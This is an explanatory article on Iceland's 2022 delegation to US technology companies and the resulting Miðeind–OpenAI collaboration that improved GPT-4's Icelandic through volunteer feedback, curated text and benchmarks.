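# Iceland's May 2022 delegation to OpenAI and other US technology companies

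## Icelandic and English-speaking software before the trip, 2014 to spring 2022

In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, and its culture and business minister, Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, led a delegation to the United States to ask some of the world's largest technology companies to support Icelandic in their products. The best-known result came from the meeting with OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. These large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and so to write it, from very large amounts of text. In *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs called the OpenAI meeting the most successful of the trip because it led the Icelandic company Miðeind and OpenAI to work together on GPT-4's Icelandic.

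### Why software makers passed Icelandic over

Language technology is software that handles human language, such as speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and spell-checking. Little of it carries over from one language to another. A company with a good English speech recogniser still needs Icelandic recordings, transcripts and vocabulary to build an Icelandic one, and that work costs nearly as much for a small market as for a large one. *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2019–2023* (Nikulásdóttir, Guðnason and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of native speakers at about 350,000, describes them as an almost negligible market, and notes that products seldom support Icelandic.

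The second obstacle is a shortage of text. Icelandic is a low-resource language, meaning that software has little digital text or speech to learn from, and its grammar makes the shortage worse. Nouns change with case and number, verbs with person, number, mood and tense, and a single ending usually expresses several of these at once. The main database of Icelandic inflection holds about 305,000 words and 6.2 million forms, or some twenty forms per word, according to *Report on the Icelandic Language*, a survey by Eiríkur Rögnvaldsson (2022), a professor emeritus at the University of Iceland. A program that learns from examples therefore encounters each form less often than it would in English, and needs more text to learn it.

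When Microsoft added Icelandic to its translation service in May 2018, it had limited training data, which Microsoft (2018) described as a significant technical challenge. Its researchers trained a first system on the translations they had, used it to translate a large amount of text that existed in only one language, and then trained the system again on that text paired with its machine translations. Quality rose markedly, both on a standard automatic score and in human evaluations. The service handled only typed Icelandic and could not yet turn speech into text.

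The gap mattered most in speech, since more and more devices took spoken commands and hardly any understood Icelandic. Google had developed an Icelandic speech recogniser with local researchers in 2011–2012, and around the same time the Polish company Ivona, which Amazon later bought, made a synthetic voice for Iceland's Association of the Visually Impaired. By 2022 Rögnvaldsson considered both outdated. Private companies also owned them, which severely limited how others could use them.

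### The evidence that English was affecting Icelandic

Icelandic was the language of government, schools, the media and nearly all workplaces, and UNESCO's vitality scale did not class it as endangered. Rögnvaldsson argued that daily life had changed faster than such scales could measure. By 2020, 98% of Icelandic households had internet access. Young people had largely switched from Icelandic television, where every programme has Icelandic subtitles or dubbing, to YouTube and Netflix, which offered very little in Icelandic. Computer games had come to involve talking with players abroad, often in English. Rögnvaldsson thought voice control might have the most far-reaching effects of all. Tourism, which had boomed, was another source of English, as was immigration. People of foreign origin made up more than 15% of the population, and many worked in shops and restaurants where customers had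 to speak English.

Rögnvaldsson and a colleague at the University of Iceland, Sigríður Sigurjónsdóttir, had set out to measure the effect. Their project, "Modeling the Linguistic Consequences of Digital Language Contact", won a grant in 2016. The researchers sent an online survey to 5,000 randomly chosen people aged 3 to 98 and then interviewed 240 of the respondents, asking how much Icelandic and English they encountered, what they thought of each language and how well they knew both.

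The most detailed published figures concern children. In *Contact without Contact*, Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues drew a sample of 1,500 children aged 3 to 12 from the national registry and obtained answers for 724 of them in 2017 and 2018. They later tested 106 of these children in person, choosing some with little exposure to English, some with an average amount and some with a lot. By the parents' estimates, English made up about 14% of the average child's language input on a typical day, or roughly 90 minutes, compared with 8 hours and 40 minutes of Icelandic. The share of English ranged from zero to 52%.

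Children who had more exposure to English knew more English words, and they knew no fewer Icelandic ones. In the survey, Sigurjónsdóttir and colleagues found a small negative link between the use of smart devices, in any language, and Icelandic vocabulary. Parental education had a larger effect, and all the factors in their model combined explained only about 3% of the differences between children. Among the children they tested in person, those with a large English vocabulary generally had a large Icelandic one too, although this link weakened with age.

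Grammar gave a little more cause for concern. The MoLiCoDiLaCo project's *Final report, 2020* reported that children with a great deal of English around them used the Icelandic subjunctive less well, and that people aged 16 to 20 who used English a lot more readily accepted non-traditional uses of the subjunctive and indicative. It found no clear evidence that English had started any new change in Icelandic grammar. Attitudes also differed by age. Teenagers of 13 to 16 associated English with entertainment and foreign travel, and Icelandic with school assignments and "correct" usage. Overall, the report concluded that the status of Icelandic was still strong.

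This is much milder than the talk of digital extinction that surrounded the subject. The children's study could have missed a slower effect, because it relied on parents' estimates, measured current exposure rather than exposure over years, and limited its survey analysis to children growing up mostly with one language. Still, the case for acting had to rest on a forecast rather than on damage already done. The forecast was that Icelanders would have to switch to English whenever they wanted to talk to a machine, and that the habit would spread.

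### From a resolution to a programme

Iceland had paid for language technology once before, in a programme from 2000 to 2004. Its main products included a database of inflections and a corpus of 25 million tokens. A corpus is a large, organised collection of text or speech for training or testing language software. A token in such a corpus is roughly a word, but the term also refers to the smaller fragments that language models split text into.

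A comparison with other countries prompted the push for something larger. In 2012 META-NET, a European research network, published reports on the technology available for 30 European languages, and Icelandic was one of four that got the lowest mark in all four areas assessed. Rögnvaldsson (2019), in *Language Technology News*, recalled that researchers then began lobbying hard. Parliament discussed the results the same year, and in 2014 it unanimously passed a resolution on making Icelandic usable in digital technology, but funding came slowly. An expert group reported in December 2014, which led to a small fund in 2015. Three specialists delivered a detailed five-year plan in June 2017, and the government adopted it as the Language Technology Programme. Work started on 1 October 2019.

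Two organisations from this period, Almannarómur and Miðeind, matter for the later dealings with OpenAI. Almannarómur ("voice of the people") is a non-profit centre that more than 20 universities, companies and disability organisations founded in 2014 to promote Icelandic language technology. In August 2018 the ministry put it in charge of running the programme. Almannarómur hired a consortium of nine members to do the research, including two universities, the national broadcaster and the Association of the Visually Impaired. The consortium also included Miðeind, a private company founded by Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson. Miðeind had already built Greynir, a program that analyses the grammar of Icelandic sentences, and under the programme it developed software to translate between Icelandic and English. Embla, the first voice assistant app for Icelandic, used Greynir to look up answers to spoken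 questions.

The published budgets differ slightly. Nikulásdóttir and colleagues estimated about €14 million for infrastructure, education and a competitive research fund, and expected another €3.6 million from industry. Rögnvaldsson gave a total of €20.2 million in 2019. Either total was large for a language technology programme. Estonia, whose language also has few speakers and complex inflection, had spent €3.4 million on its first national programme and about €5.5 million on its second. The Icelandic planners had studied Estonia closely. Estonia's second programme had invited researchers to propose projects, which left some needs unmet and produced more prototypes than stable software, with weak ties to business. Iceland instead chose five core projects in advance (language resources, speech recognition, speech synthesis, machine translation, and spelling and grammar checking) and involved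 companies from the start.

By early 2022 the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, the main collection of Icelandic text, had grown from 1.3 billion words to almost 1.9 billion tokens, most of them from newspapers and broadcast news. A parallel corpus matched 3.5 million segments of Icelandic with their English equivalents. For speech synthesis, eight people had recorded a total of 12,780 minutes of short sentences. Rögnvaldsson still thought even the larger text collections were far too small to develop and train AI models. The programme's new speech recogniser and synthesiser existed only as prototypes. A European comparison of more than 11,500 tools and datasets in January 2022 also found little support for Icelandic, placing it just above the "weak or no support" band. The comparison counted entries in a catalogue and did not test how well they worked.

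### Free licences and donated voices

The government decided to release everything the programme made under open licences, so anyone could download the data and software for free and use them in commercial products. Nikulásdóttir and colleagues had seen the drawback of closed software in Google Translate, which Icelanders used widely but whose code and training data nobody outside Google could improve or reuse. Public money covered the full cost of the core projects, and a separate fund repaid companies half of their eligible costs for developing products with Icelandic language technology. The open licences spared foreign companies the cost of collecting Icelandic data, which had been one reason to leave the language out. But they did not oblige any company to use the data, so someone still had to persuade companies to include Icelandic.

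Collecting speech data required the public's help, because a recogniser has to handle many voices, ages and accents. Almannarómur, Reykjavík University and the consultancy Deloitte built a website, Samrómur, where anyone could read sentences aloud and donate the recordings. In February 2021 the Government of Iceland, in *UNESCO International Mother Language Day 2021* (2021), asked people to take part, especially speakers with a foreign background. President Guðni was the campaign's patron. Companies and institutions also competed to read the most sentences in a contest called "Reddum málinu!" (roughly, "Let's save the language!"). In his newsletter, *Fréttapistill frá forseta Íslands*, Guðni described handing out the awards on Icelandic Language Day in November 2021.

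In November 2021 the collection held 135,000 minutes of speech from 22,000 people. In a presentation the following June, Rögnvaldsson (2022) reported 247,800 minutes (more than 4,000 hours) from 28,000 people, or around one in thirteen speakers of Icelandic.

### Asking companies directly

Icelanders had begun to approach foreign companies before the programme started. When Microsoft launched its Icelandic translation service in 2018, Iceland's president was in Seattle for the opening of the Nordic Museum. He visited the company's headquarters with language-technology researchers and business people and tried the new service.

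Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, education and culture minister from 2017 and culture and business minister from November 2021, used the same method with Disney. The company's streaming service, Disney+, launched in Iceland in September 2020. Iceland Monitor's *Major Minus that Disney Plus Doesn't Speak Icelandic* (2020) reported that children could not watch *Aladdin* or *The Lion King* in Icelandic on the service, although Icelandic versions existed and Disney owned the rights. MultiLingual's *No Icelandic for Disney+* repeated remarks by the translator Thorarinn Eldjarn, who wondered whether Disney thought Iceland too small to bother with or assumed that everyone there understood English.

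On 1 February 2021 Alfreðsdóttir wrote to Disney's chief executive, Robert Chapek, asking for Icelandic to be included on Disney+. In the letter, which IceNews quoted in *Request made for Disney+ to include Icelandic language*, she cited children who encountered English every day and needed a thorough knowledge of their first language. Disney's head for the Nordic and Baltic countries, Hans van Rijn, replied that Icelandic dubbing and subtitles would start appearing over the following months, according to NordenBladet. Disney gave a fuller answer in June, saying it was preparing more than 600 titles with Icelandic subtitles or dubbing, including *Peter Pan* and *Pinocchio*.

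The episode showed that a minister's letter could persuade a company as large as Disney, but the request was easy to meet because much of the dubbing was already done. The same year, Alfreðsdóttir wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to ask for Icelandic in the voice and text functions of Apple's systems, which would take engineering work. Nordic Labour Journal's *Small languages need big language's help to reach IT giants* quoted the letter, in which she pointed out that few countries could match Iceland for internet coverage or the number of gadgets people owned. Greenland's experience suggests that companies could ignore such requests. Beatrine Heilmann, who led Greenland's language secretariat, told the journal that it had tried for two years to get a Greenlandic spell-checker into Microsoft Office. Its letters to the big companies got either no reply or a standard one.

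By spring 2022 Almannarómur was in talks with Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google. Nordic Labour Journal's *Siri starts speaking Icelandic "in 12–18 months"* reported that a deal with Microsoft on the use of Icelandic language technology had been announced in February. The article gave no terms and described negotiations with Microsoft as ongoing, so the deal looks more like a first step than a finished contract. Talks with the other four companies had not yet produced a deal.

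Almannarómur's director, Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, told the journal that Iceland, unlike other countries with small languages, had built its data and tools around what the companies needed, and so had a product to offer them. "We ask them what they need from us," she said, whereas other countries asked what the companies could do for them. Almannarómur hoped to reach agreements with most of the companies before the end of 2022.

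## The May 2022 trip: who was met, what was asked and why

### The delegation

President Guðni flew to California on Sunday 15 May 2022. The next day, the Office of the President of Iceland named the delegation's six members and listed the president as its leader in a press release, *Forseti til Bandaríkjanna* ("President to the United States", 2022). The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs later wrote that the president and its minister, Lilja Alfreðsdóttir, had led the delegation together. *Government of Iceland*, OpenAI's web article about the work that followed, credits the president's initiative.

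Guðni, a historian, held a largely ceremonial office as president, so he could not promise money or legislation. But he could help the delegation reach senior people, and he knew the subject as patron of Samrómur, the public collection of voice recordings. Alfreðsdóttir represented the government, which had paid for most of the Icelandic data, and she had already written to Disney and Apple about the language.

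The other four came from business and research. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, the director of Almannarómur, was already negotiating with several of the companies. Jón Guðnason headed the artificial intelligence centre at Reykjavík University and had co-written the 2020 paper on the Language Technology Programme, so he could answer technical questions about the data. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson had founded Miðeind, which made working products in Icelandic, including the voice assistant Embla. Halldór Benjamín Þorbergsson ran Samtök atvinnulífsins, the confederation of Icelandic employers. Its members were potential customers for software that could process Icelandic, which is probably why he was included.

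The travelling party was larger than the official delegation of six. In Boston, MIT News counted about a dozen people besides the president, including the head of his office, Sif Gunnarsdóttir, and Nikulás Hannigan, Iceland's consul general and trade commissioner in the United States.

### From San Jose to Boston

The president's office planned for the group to visit the headquarters of Apple and Meta on Monday 16 May and meet OpenAI's chief executive on Tuesday. On Wednesday the group would fly to Seattle, where Guðni would open an evening event for investors and technology start-ups at the National Nordic Museum. On Thursday he would speak at the Nordic Innovation Summit, a conference at the same museum, before the group went on to the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft. The group would spend Friday at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and fly home that evening.

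Guðmundsdóttir had told Nordic Labour Journal about talks with four of these companies and with Google, but had not mentioned OpenAI. It is unclear why the delegation added OpenAI to its itinerary and left out Google.

Later accounts confirm that all five company meetings on the schedule took place. While the group was still on the West Coast, Alfreðsdóttir wrote on Facebook about the visit to Apple. In Iceland Monitor's *Icelandic needs a presence in the digital arena to survive*, Guðni spoke of the meetings with Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *Head start for Icelandic*, a Government of Iceland press release from March 2023, confirms that the delegation met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

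Altman is the only company representative named in these accounts as attending a private meeting. Nikko Strom, a scientist at Amazon, and Arul Menezes, an engineer at Microsoft, appeared with Guðni on a public panel in Seattle. They may also have attended the talks at their companies' headquarters, but this is unclear from the reports of the panel. The accounts do not name the people who received the delegation at Apple and Meta.

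The MIT visit is much better documented. MIT had no consumer product to add Icelandic to, but Daniela Rus, who directed its computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory, discussed with the group how AI could recognise and translate languages. At the Media Lab, a research centre for technology and design, the doctoral student Pedro Colon-Hernandez gave a talk on software that processes human language. Other conversations had little to do with Icelandic. Krystyn Van Vliet, an associate provost, described the university's research and the cluster of companies around it, and Scott Stern, a management professor, talked about regional entrepreneurship. The delegation also had lunch with Icelandic academics from MIT and elsewhere in the Boston area. Together with the investors' evening in Seattle, this part of the programme resembled an ordinary trade and research visit.

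### What Iceland asked for and what it offered

The delegation wanted Icelandic in products that people already used. The president's office said the aim was for Icelandic to have a place in the newest language technology, so that Icelanders could speak it to computers and devices. Guðmundsdóttir had told Nordic Labour Journal she was optimistic that Apple's voice assistant Siri, Amazon's Alexa and the Google Home smart speaker would understand Icelandic within 12 to 18 months.

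Software made in Iceland could meet only part of this need. Embla answered spoken questions in Icelandic, but people had to find and install the app, whereas Siri came with every iPhone and could operate the phone. Guðmundsdóttir later told OpenAI that gathering data and building programs locally was not enough, because Icelandic had to be in the applications people used every day. Only the companies that owned those applications could add Icelandic to them.

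In return, the delegation offered data and help. The programme's open datasets and tools were already available from CLARIN-IS, the Icelandic branch of a European network that stores language resources for researchers. The delegation also meant to show how easily a company could add Icelandic and to support any that did. The ministry's paper does not specify what this support would have been.

The data gave Iceland no bargaining power, because any of the five companies could have taken it without meeting anyone. But a visit could bring the data to the attention of people senior enough to assign engineers to the work, and put those engineers in touch with the people who had made it. Iceland had paid for the part of the work it could do alone, but the companies would still have to adapt their own systems, test them and maintain Icelandic in every later version.

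Guðni told Iceland Monitor that company representatives were impressed by a large database that Iceland had been building since 2019. It held more than three million sentences, and over 30,000 people had been involved in some way. The article does not name the database, but it was almost certainly Samrómur. Rögnvaldsson reported a similar number of contributors, 28,000, in June. His total of 247,800 minutes of speech also fits, since it works out to about five seconds per sentence, a plausible time for reading a short one. The collection of matched Icelandic and English text was similar in size, at 3.5 million segments, but it did not depend on thousands of volunteers.

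Such recordings suited a request that was mainly about speech. They would have been less directly useful to OpenAI, whose GPT models learned from written text.

### The case for a small language

The delegation's most urgent argument concerned children. Guðni told Iceland Monitor that young Icelanders were already used to talking to their gadgets in English, and that Icelandic needed a presence in the digital world to survive. Children used English because the gadgets did not support Icelandic. It was unclear whether this habit would weaken Icelandic. The survey of 2017 and 2018 had found that children with more exposure to English knew no fewer Icelandic words, but it took place before many of them would have grown up with voice assistants.

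Guðmundsdóttir made a broader version of the argument to Nordic Labour Journal, saying that Icelandic would continue to exist only if people could use it "in every area of our daily lives". This is too strong as a general rule about languages. Faroese, the closest living relative of Icelandic, survived for centuries as a spoken language while Danish was the language of church, law and schools in the Faroe Islands. Her claim is more convincing as a description of what Icelanders stood to lose. Unlike most languages with so few speakers, Icelandic was used for nearly everything, from small talk to legislation, but it did not work at all with voice-controlled devices, which were a new part of daily life.

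The language also had a political meaning. President of Iceland newsletters had noted in May 2020 that Icelanders could still read their old stories without much difficulty. In September 2022, four months after the trip, Guðni called the language a crucial factor in the founding of the republic in 1944 in his *Address at the Opening of Althingi* (Jóhannesson, 2022). He complained that Siri did not understand Icelandic, while "our very own Embla" was still learning it. He also recalled a town crier's old announcement that people in an Icelandic town should use Icelandic. He was not proposing to shut other languages out, since in the same passage he asked native speakers to be patient with immigrants who were still learning Icelandic.

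In Seattle, Guðni made arguments that could appeal to listeners with no particular interest in Iceland. GeekWire (2022), a Seattle technology news site, reported on his speech and the panel that followed. "No language should be left behind," he told the audience. He added that he had no problem with English and that his wife, Eliza Reid, was born in Canada, but he wanted smaller languages to last and technology to be "a force for good". To show the problem, he asked Siri from the stage whether it spoke Icelandic, and it replied that it had no answer for that.

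He also spoke about disabled people. Voice-controlled devices can change the life of someone who has difficulty using their hands, speech-to-text software helps people with hearing loss, and audio players help blind people. This argument relied least on predictions about the future of Icelandic, because disabled people who were not comfortable in English were already missing out on tools that English speakers had.

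All these arguments faced the same commercial difficulty. Most Icelanders spoke English, as OpenAI also points out in its article. This made Icelandic seem vulnerable, but it also meant that Icelanders could buy an English-speaking device and manage with it, so a company that left Icelandic out would lose few sales.

That helps explain why the delegation appealed to the companies' sense of responsibility. Guðmundsdóttir had noted that the companies had great influence over the future of languages and that their own diversity policies covered language. Guðni said after the meetings that company representatives were aware of the social responsibility that came with a very large platform. At MIT he said that including Icelandic in translation and voice software would serve Iceland's interest and also "the benefit of mankind".

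The moral and practical arguments were in some tension. If no language should be left behind, the same duty applied to Greenlandic, the Sámi languages and thousands of others, and a company that accepted it could reasonably start with the languages with the most speakers. The practical argument was that Icelandic came with free data, tools and experts, which few languages of its size could offer. This gave companies a reason to choose Icelandic early, but it could not help communities without a €20 million programme.

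### How the companies answered

The companies were friendly and made few commitments. Alfreðsdóttir gave the earliest report in a Facebook post, which Iceland Monitor quoted in *Exciting times ahead*. She wrote that the group heard at Apple that few nations were ahead of Iceland in developing new language technology. She took this as a sign that the country was on the right path and credited the public, scientists, entrepreneurs and government spending. She was optimistic about getting results.

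Apple's compliment is hard to reconcile with the European comparison of January 2022, which placed Icelandic just above the lowest band for the number of tools and datasets available. Apple may have been thinking of how quickly a small country had organised the work, or of its decision to release everything for free. It may also have been being polite. Alfreðsdóttir did not report any promise to add Icelandic to Siri.

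Guðni gave Iceland Monitor a similar summary, saying that the companies' representatives had agreed that the idea was good and that the meetings had gone really well. He did not mention an agreement, a product or a date.

The Seattle panel is more informative because Strom and Menezes spoke for themselves. Strom told the audience that Alexa spoke 17 languages, none of them Icelandic. Amazon was adding more, but the work took time, and language datasets raised privacy problems. Samrómur may have offered a way around some of the privacy problems, since its volunteers had recorded their voices to donate them.

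Strom also described a change in method that mattered more for small languages. Amazon had previously added languages one at a time, but it was now using machine learning in which, as GeekWire quoted him, "one language can learn from another language". Such a system trains on many languages together and can apply what it learns about speech in the larger ones to a smaller one, so it needs fewer recordings of each new language. That would lower the fixed cost that had kept Icelandic out of so many products. Strom said Amazon's goal was for everyone to be able to use Alexa, but he did not say when it would be available in Icelandic.

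Microsoft's translation service, by contrast, had included Icelandic since 2018. Menezes said the service covered 111 languages. The Sámi languages of northern Europe were not among them. He agreed that technology products should include a wide range of languages, calling language "the basis for culture and society", and mentioned a Microsoft initiative to preserve endangered ones. GeekWire reported no new commitment from him on Icelandic and did not cover that day's visits to the two companies' headquarters.

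### The meeting with OpenAI

Unlike the other four companies, OpenAI had no phone, smart speaker or operating system, and no voice assistant that it could add Icelandic to. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. In May, OpenAI's main language product was GPT-3, a model that other companies could build into their own software. According to the Government of Iceland, GPT-3 could use Icelandic to some extent.

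The meeting attracted little attention at the time. Iceland Monitor's report on Guðni's return named the four larger companies but not OpenAI, which it grouped under "others". When he told parliament in September about the threat to Icelandic in the digital world, he still used Siri as his example.

Neither OpenAI nor the Icelandic government appears to have published an account of the conversation. The government stated in a March 2023 press release that the cooperation on GPT-4 resulted from the visit, but not who proposed it or what Altman said. It is therefore unclear whether the delegation brought a specific request to OpenAI or made the same general appeal it made to the other companies. One member of the delegation, Þorsteinsson, ran a company able to do the technical work.

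## From the OpenAI meeting to GPT-4 and its successors, May 2022 to September 2024

### The gap between the meeting and the announcement

The public record shows little about how the May 2022 meeting with Altman led to joint work on GPT-4. Miðeind's list of its own announcements, *Fréttir og greinar* ("News and articles"), first mentions OpenAI on 14 March 2023, the day the cooperation became public. The list begins only in February 2023, so it cannot show when the work began. Þorsteinsson has commented on the training and what he hoped would come of it, but not on how he and OpenAI kept in touch after the delegation went home.

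When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had spent six months aligning the model, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website. Aligning meant training GPT-4 to get facts right, follow directions and refuse requests outside set limits. That work would have started around September 2022. The Government of Iceland wrote in March 2023 that volunteers had been training GPT-4 in Icelandic for "the past few weeks", which puts their part in early 2023, near the end of the six months. There is no public account of what the two sides did in the roughly eight months after the meeting. OpenAI may have been waiting until it had a model ready to train.

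### A failed attempt with GPT-3

Miðeind tried to improve GPT-3's Icelandic before the GPT-4 work, but OpenAI does not say when. The attempt may have come before the May 2022 meeting, in which case Þorsteinsson had a specific problem to describe there, or after it, which would account for part of the time between the meeting and the GPT-4 work.

The method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Þorsteinsson's team used 300,000 examples in Icelandic, but the training achieved little. He told OpenAI that GPT-3 had been unable to write correct Icelandic.

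A likely reason is that fine-tuning works best when a model already has most of the ability it needs. For example, a model that already writes good English can be fine-tuned to answer customers politely or summarise contracts. GPT-3 had been trained mainly on English and other large languages, so it had to learn Icelandic as well as the task from the examples. Because Icelandic words have many inflected forms, 300,000 examples were apparently too few.

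### How the volunteers trained GPT-4

GPT-4 started with much better Icelandic, but OpenAI acknowledged that the model still made grammatical errors, got facts about Icelandic culture wrong and wrote "translationese", text that reads like a literal translation. Þorsteinsson put together a team of 40 volunteers to work on these faults through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

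A volunteer who was a native speaker of Icelandic gave GPT-4 a prompt, picked the best of the model's four answers, and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI used the results to train the model further. In the usual form of RLHF, developers use such choices to train a second model that predicts people's preferences, and then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. They can also train the language model to imitate the edited answers directly. OpenAI does not explain how it combined the choices and the edited answers. Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs mentions only the ideal prompts and answers, which suggests that the editing mattered at least as much as the choosing.

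One of OpenAI's examples is a question about whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in their prams. GPT-4 answered that they do, especially in spring and summer, and that many parents think fresh air is good for them. The content was sensible, but the Icelandic had several errors. The model wrote *fersk hrein vindur* for "fresh clean wind", giving feminine endings to two adjectives that describe a masculine noun, and the editor corrected this to *ferskur hreinn vindur*. The editor also changed a plural verb and adjective to the singular, restored a missing *að* in the phrase for "in addition", and put the accent back on *rólegri* ("calmer"), but missed *nægur klætt* in the advice to check that the baby is dressed warmly enough. Icelandic needs an adverb there instead of the adjective *nægur*. Even a short answer took careful editing, and an error that an editor missed could go into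 the training data as an example of good Icelandic.

Another example tests cultural knowledge by asking for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, Andrés Önd. GPT-3 produced the made-up name "Donaldi Kjáni" (Donaldi the Fool), ChatGPT gave the English name, and GPT-4 got it right. OpenAI does not indicate whether GPT-4 gave this answer before or after the volunteers' work, so the improvement may have come entirely from its larger general training. The same uncertainty applies to the way GPT-4 adapted its answers to the language of the question. When asked in Icelandic how many members sat in parliament, it gave the figure for Iceland's Althingi, 63. When asked in English, it listed other countries' parliaments.

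### The claim about 100 examples

OpenAI states that RLHF "produces results with just 100 examples", and that this makes the process more feasible for other low-resource languages. The GPT-3 attempt used 300,000 examples, but the two attempts differed in model as well as method. GPT-4 already wrote fairly good Icelandic, and the volunteers were correcting its answers. OpenAI did not report results for GPT-3 trained on 100 edited answers, or for GPT-4 trained on 300,000 ordinary examples, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in examples came from RLHF.

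The word "results" is also vague. OpenAI gives no score from before or after the training and does not say whether 100 examples improved the model's Icelandic in general or only one kind of answer. It also does not say how many examples the volunteers produced in total. The 40 volunteers worked for several weeks, so they almost certainly made many more than 100, which would be only two or three each.

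The figure does support Þorsteinsson's narrower claim that a team could now start from a large model's general abilities instead of collecting a big dataset for every new use. This helps with a language the model has already partly learned, but much less with one that has almost no text online, because a hundred corrections cannot supply vocabulary and grammar the model never encountered. After one round of RLHF, OpenAI wrote that there was still room for improvement in Icelandic, and that the team would continue until Icelandic companies could use GPT-4 in their own interactive services.

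### The announcement of 14 March 2023

The Icelandic government announced the cooperation on the day OpenAI launched GPT-4. According to the government's press release, Icelandic was the first language other than English to feature in the model's development phase. The cooperation was one of six special projects OpenAI was running in connection with the release, and the only one about a nation's language.

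GPT-4 could write in many languages because its training text contained them. Icelandic was different because native speakers had worked with OpenAI before the launch to improve the model's command of it. *Hi, my name is ChatGPT and I speak Icelandic*, an article in the University of Iceland's student newspaper, Stúdentablaðið, wrongly said that ChatGPT now spoke two languages, English and Icelandic. The student writer was impressed by how quickly the chatbot had learned, but noticed Danish words in its answers.

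Alfreðsdóttir called the news "a fantastic milestone for our language" and a testament to the work of the Language Technology Programme. She said Iceland would gain a distinct advantage from the cooperation, although most of the possibilities were still unexplored. Guðni was more guarded, saying AI could help to promote the world's languages and maintain diversity among nations if people implemented it with care.

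The government also invited the public to a meeting titled "The Future answers in Icelandic" at Gróska, a venue in Reykjavík, on Monday 20 March. The programme was to cover the progress of Icelandic language technology, the next steps and the work with OpenAI in more detail. OpenAI's head of public policy, Anna Makanju, and a product manager, Angela Jiang, were due to take part.

### Who received the credit

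The government's press release traced the cooperation to a visit by the president and "ministers", although Alfreðsdóttir was the only minister on the official list of delegates. OpenAI credited the president's initiative and the help of private industry in an article that does not mention Alfreðsdóttir. The European Commission (2023) repeated OpenAI's account almost word for word in a factsheet on digital government in Iceland, and the student newspaper also wrote of a delegation led by the president.

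In the press release, Almannarómur's director, Guðmundsdóttir, said the specialists' efforts had made it possible to approach the world's leading technology companies, and that the milestone "belongs to us all". She had good reason to stress this, since Almannarómur had run the programme, but it also fits what is known of the work, as Miðeind recruited the volunteers who corrected the answers.

Alfreðsdóttir's role is less clear. She joined the trip, her ministry was responsible for the language programme, and she had been writing to foreign companies about Icelandic since 2021. In May 2023 she appointed the steering group that planned the programme's next phase, according to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). But no published account describes what she did at the OpenAI meeting or in the months after it, and the description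 of her as joint leader of the delegation comes from her own ministry. She probably mattered more to the years of public funding behind the request than to the deal with OpenAI.

Even the link to the funded programme was weaker in March 2023 than her statement implied. The published descriptions of the first round of training mention examples that volunteers corrected by hand but not the programme's large text collections, which became important later in the year.

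### Four billion words and a set of tests

In November 2023 OpenAI invited other organisations to supply training data. SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, reported that the Icelandic government and Miðeind had signed up before the scheme's launch on 9 November. OpenAI's *Data Partnerships* listed them as its first example and described the work as "integrating their curated datasets" to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. On 14 November Miðeind announced that it had helped make GPT-4 much better at Icelandic.

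By September 2024, Iceland had made more than 4 billion words of good Icelandic text available to OpenAI, according to Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. Large amounts of ordinary text help a model learn how people use the language, whereas edited answers like the volunteers' mostly help it learn how to respond. OpenAI used Icelandic text to make targeted improvements in GPT-4 Turbo (a later version of GPT-4) and in all its models after that.

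The total was about twice the size of the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus in early 2022, so much of the text must have come from elsewhere or from later additions. The ministry does not list the sources. It recommends that language communities collect text from the web and clean it themselves, because developers' general filters can miss problems that a speaker would recognise. Web text tends to be of lower quality in small languages than in large ones, and training a model on it without filtering can make the model worse.

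In its invitation, OpenAI had asked for large datasets that the public could not already easily get online. Much of Iceland's data was free to download, so its value to OpenAI probably came partly from the cleaning and from access to people who could judge the results.

Miðeind also supplied benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for measuring and comparing models. The ministry reports that these helped guide OpenAI's developers, showed gradual improvement with each update, and gave some idea of how much text a small language needs and what kind. A team can make some benchmarks by translating English ones and having people check the result, but others have to be based on the local culture. *WikiQA-IS* (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, which Miðeind built with GPT-4's help to test knowledge of Icelandic culture and history.

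### Why tokens made Icelandic slower and more expensive

Miðeind's experiments also exposed a problem with how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, or word fragments. Developers choose the list of possible tokens statistically before training and cannot change it afterwards. The list typically contains 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to the ministry. Because the statistics come mostly from English text, common English words and parts of words get their own tokens, while a common Icelandic ending may not. The model then has to build the Icelandic word from several smaller tokens.

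Suppose an English passage takes 1,000 tokens and its Icelandic translation takes 2,000. The model writes one token at a time, so the Icelandic version needs twice as many steps. It also costs twice as much for a business that pays by the token, and takes up twice as much of the model's limited space for text.

Some of the calculation grows faster than the number of tokens. The model compares each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The ministry wrote that the amount of calculation is proportional to the square of the length, which is a simplification, because other parts of the calculation only double, and these make up most of the work in short texts. But a language with poor token coverage needs more tokens for the same text, and its disadvantage does increase as texts get longer.

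Miðeind told OpenAI's developers about these inefficiencies and about weak support for rare letters. According to the ministry, the exchange helped later models, especially GPT-4o, handle many languages better. GPT-4o had a larger and more multilingual token list. It is hard to know how much weight OpenAI gave the Icelandic feedback. Languages with hundreds of millions of speakers, such as Hindi, had the same problem, so the company had strong commercial reasons to change the list anyway.

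### Proposals for other languages

The ministry wrote *The Icelandic Approach* with Almannarómur and Miðeind to advise others based on this experience. The paper proposed an international project involving AI companies, researchers, governments, language communities and bodies such as UNESCO. The project would share datasets and licensing guidelines, fund research and maintain common benchmarks. One proposal was a single score that combined a model's average performance across languages with how much its performance varied between them, so that a company could not earn a high score by doing very well in English and badly in Icelandic.

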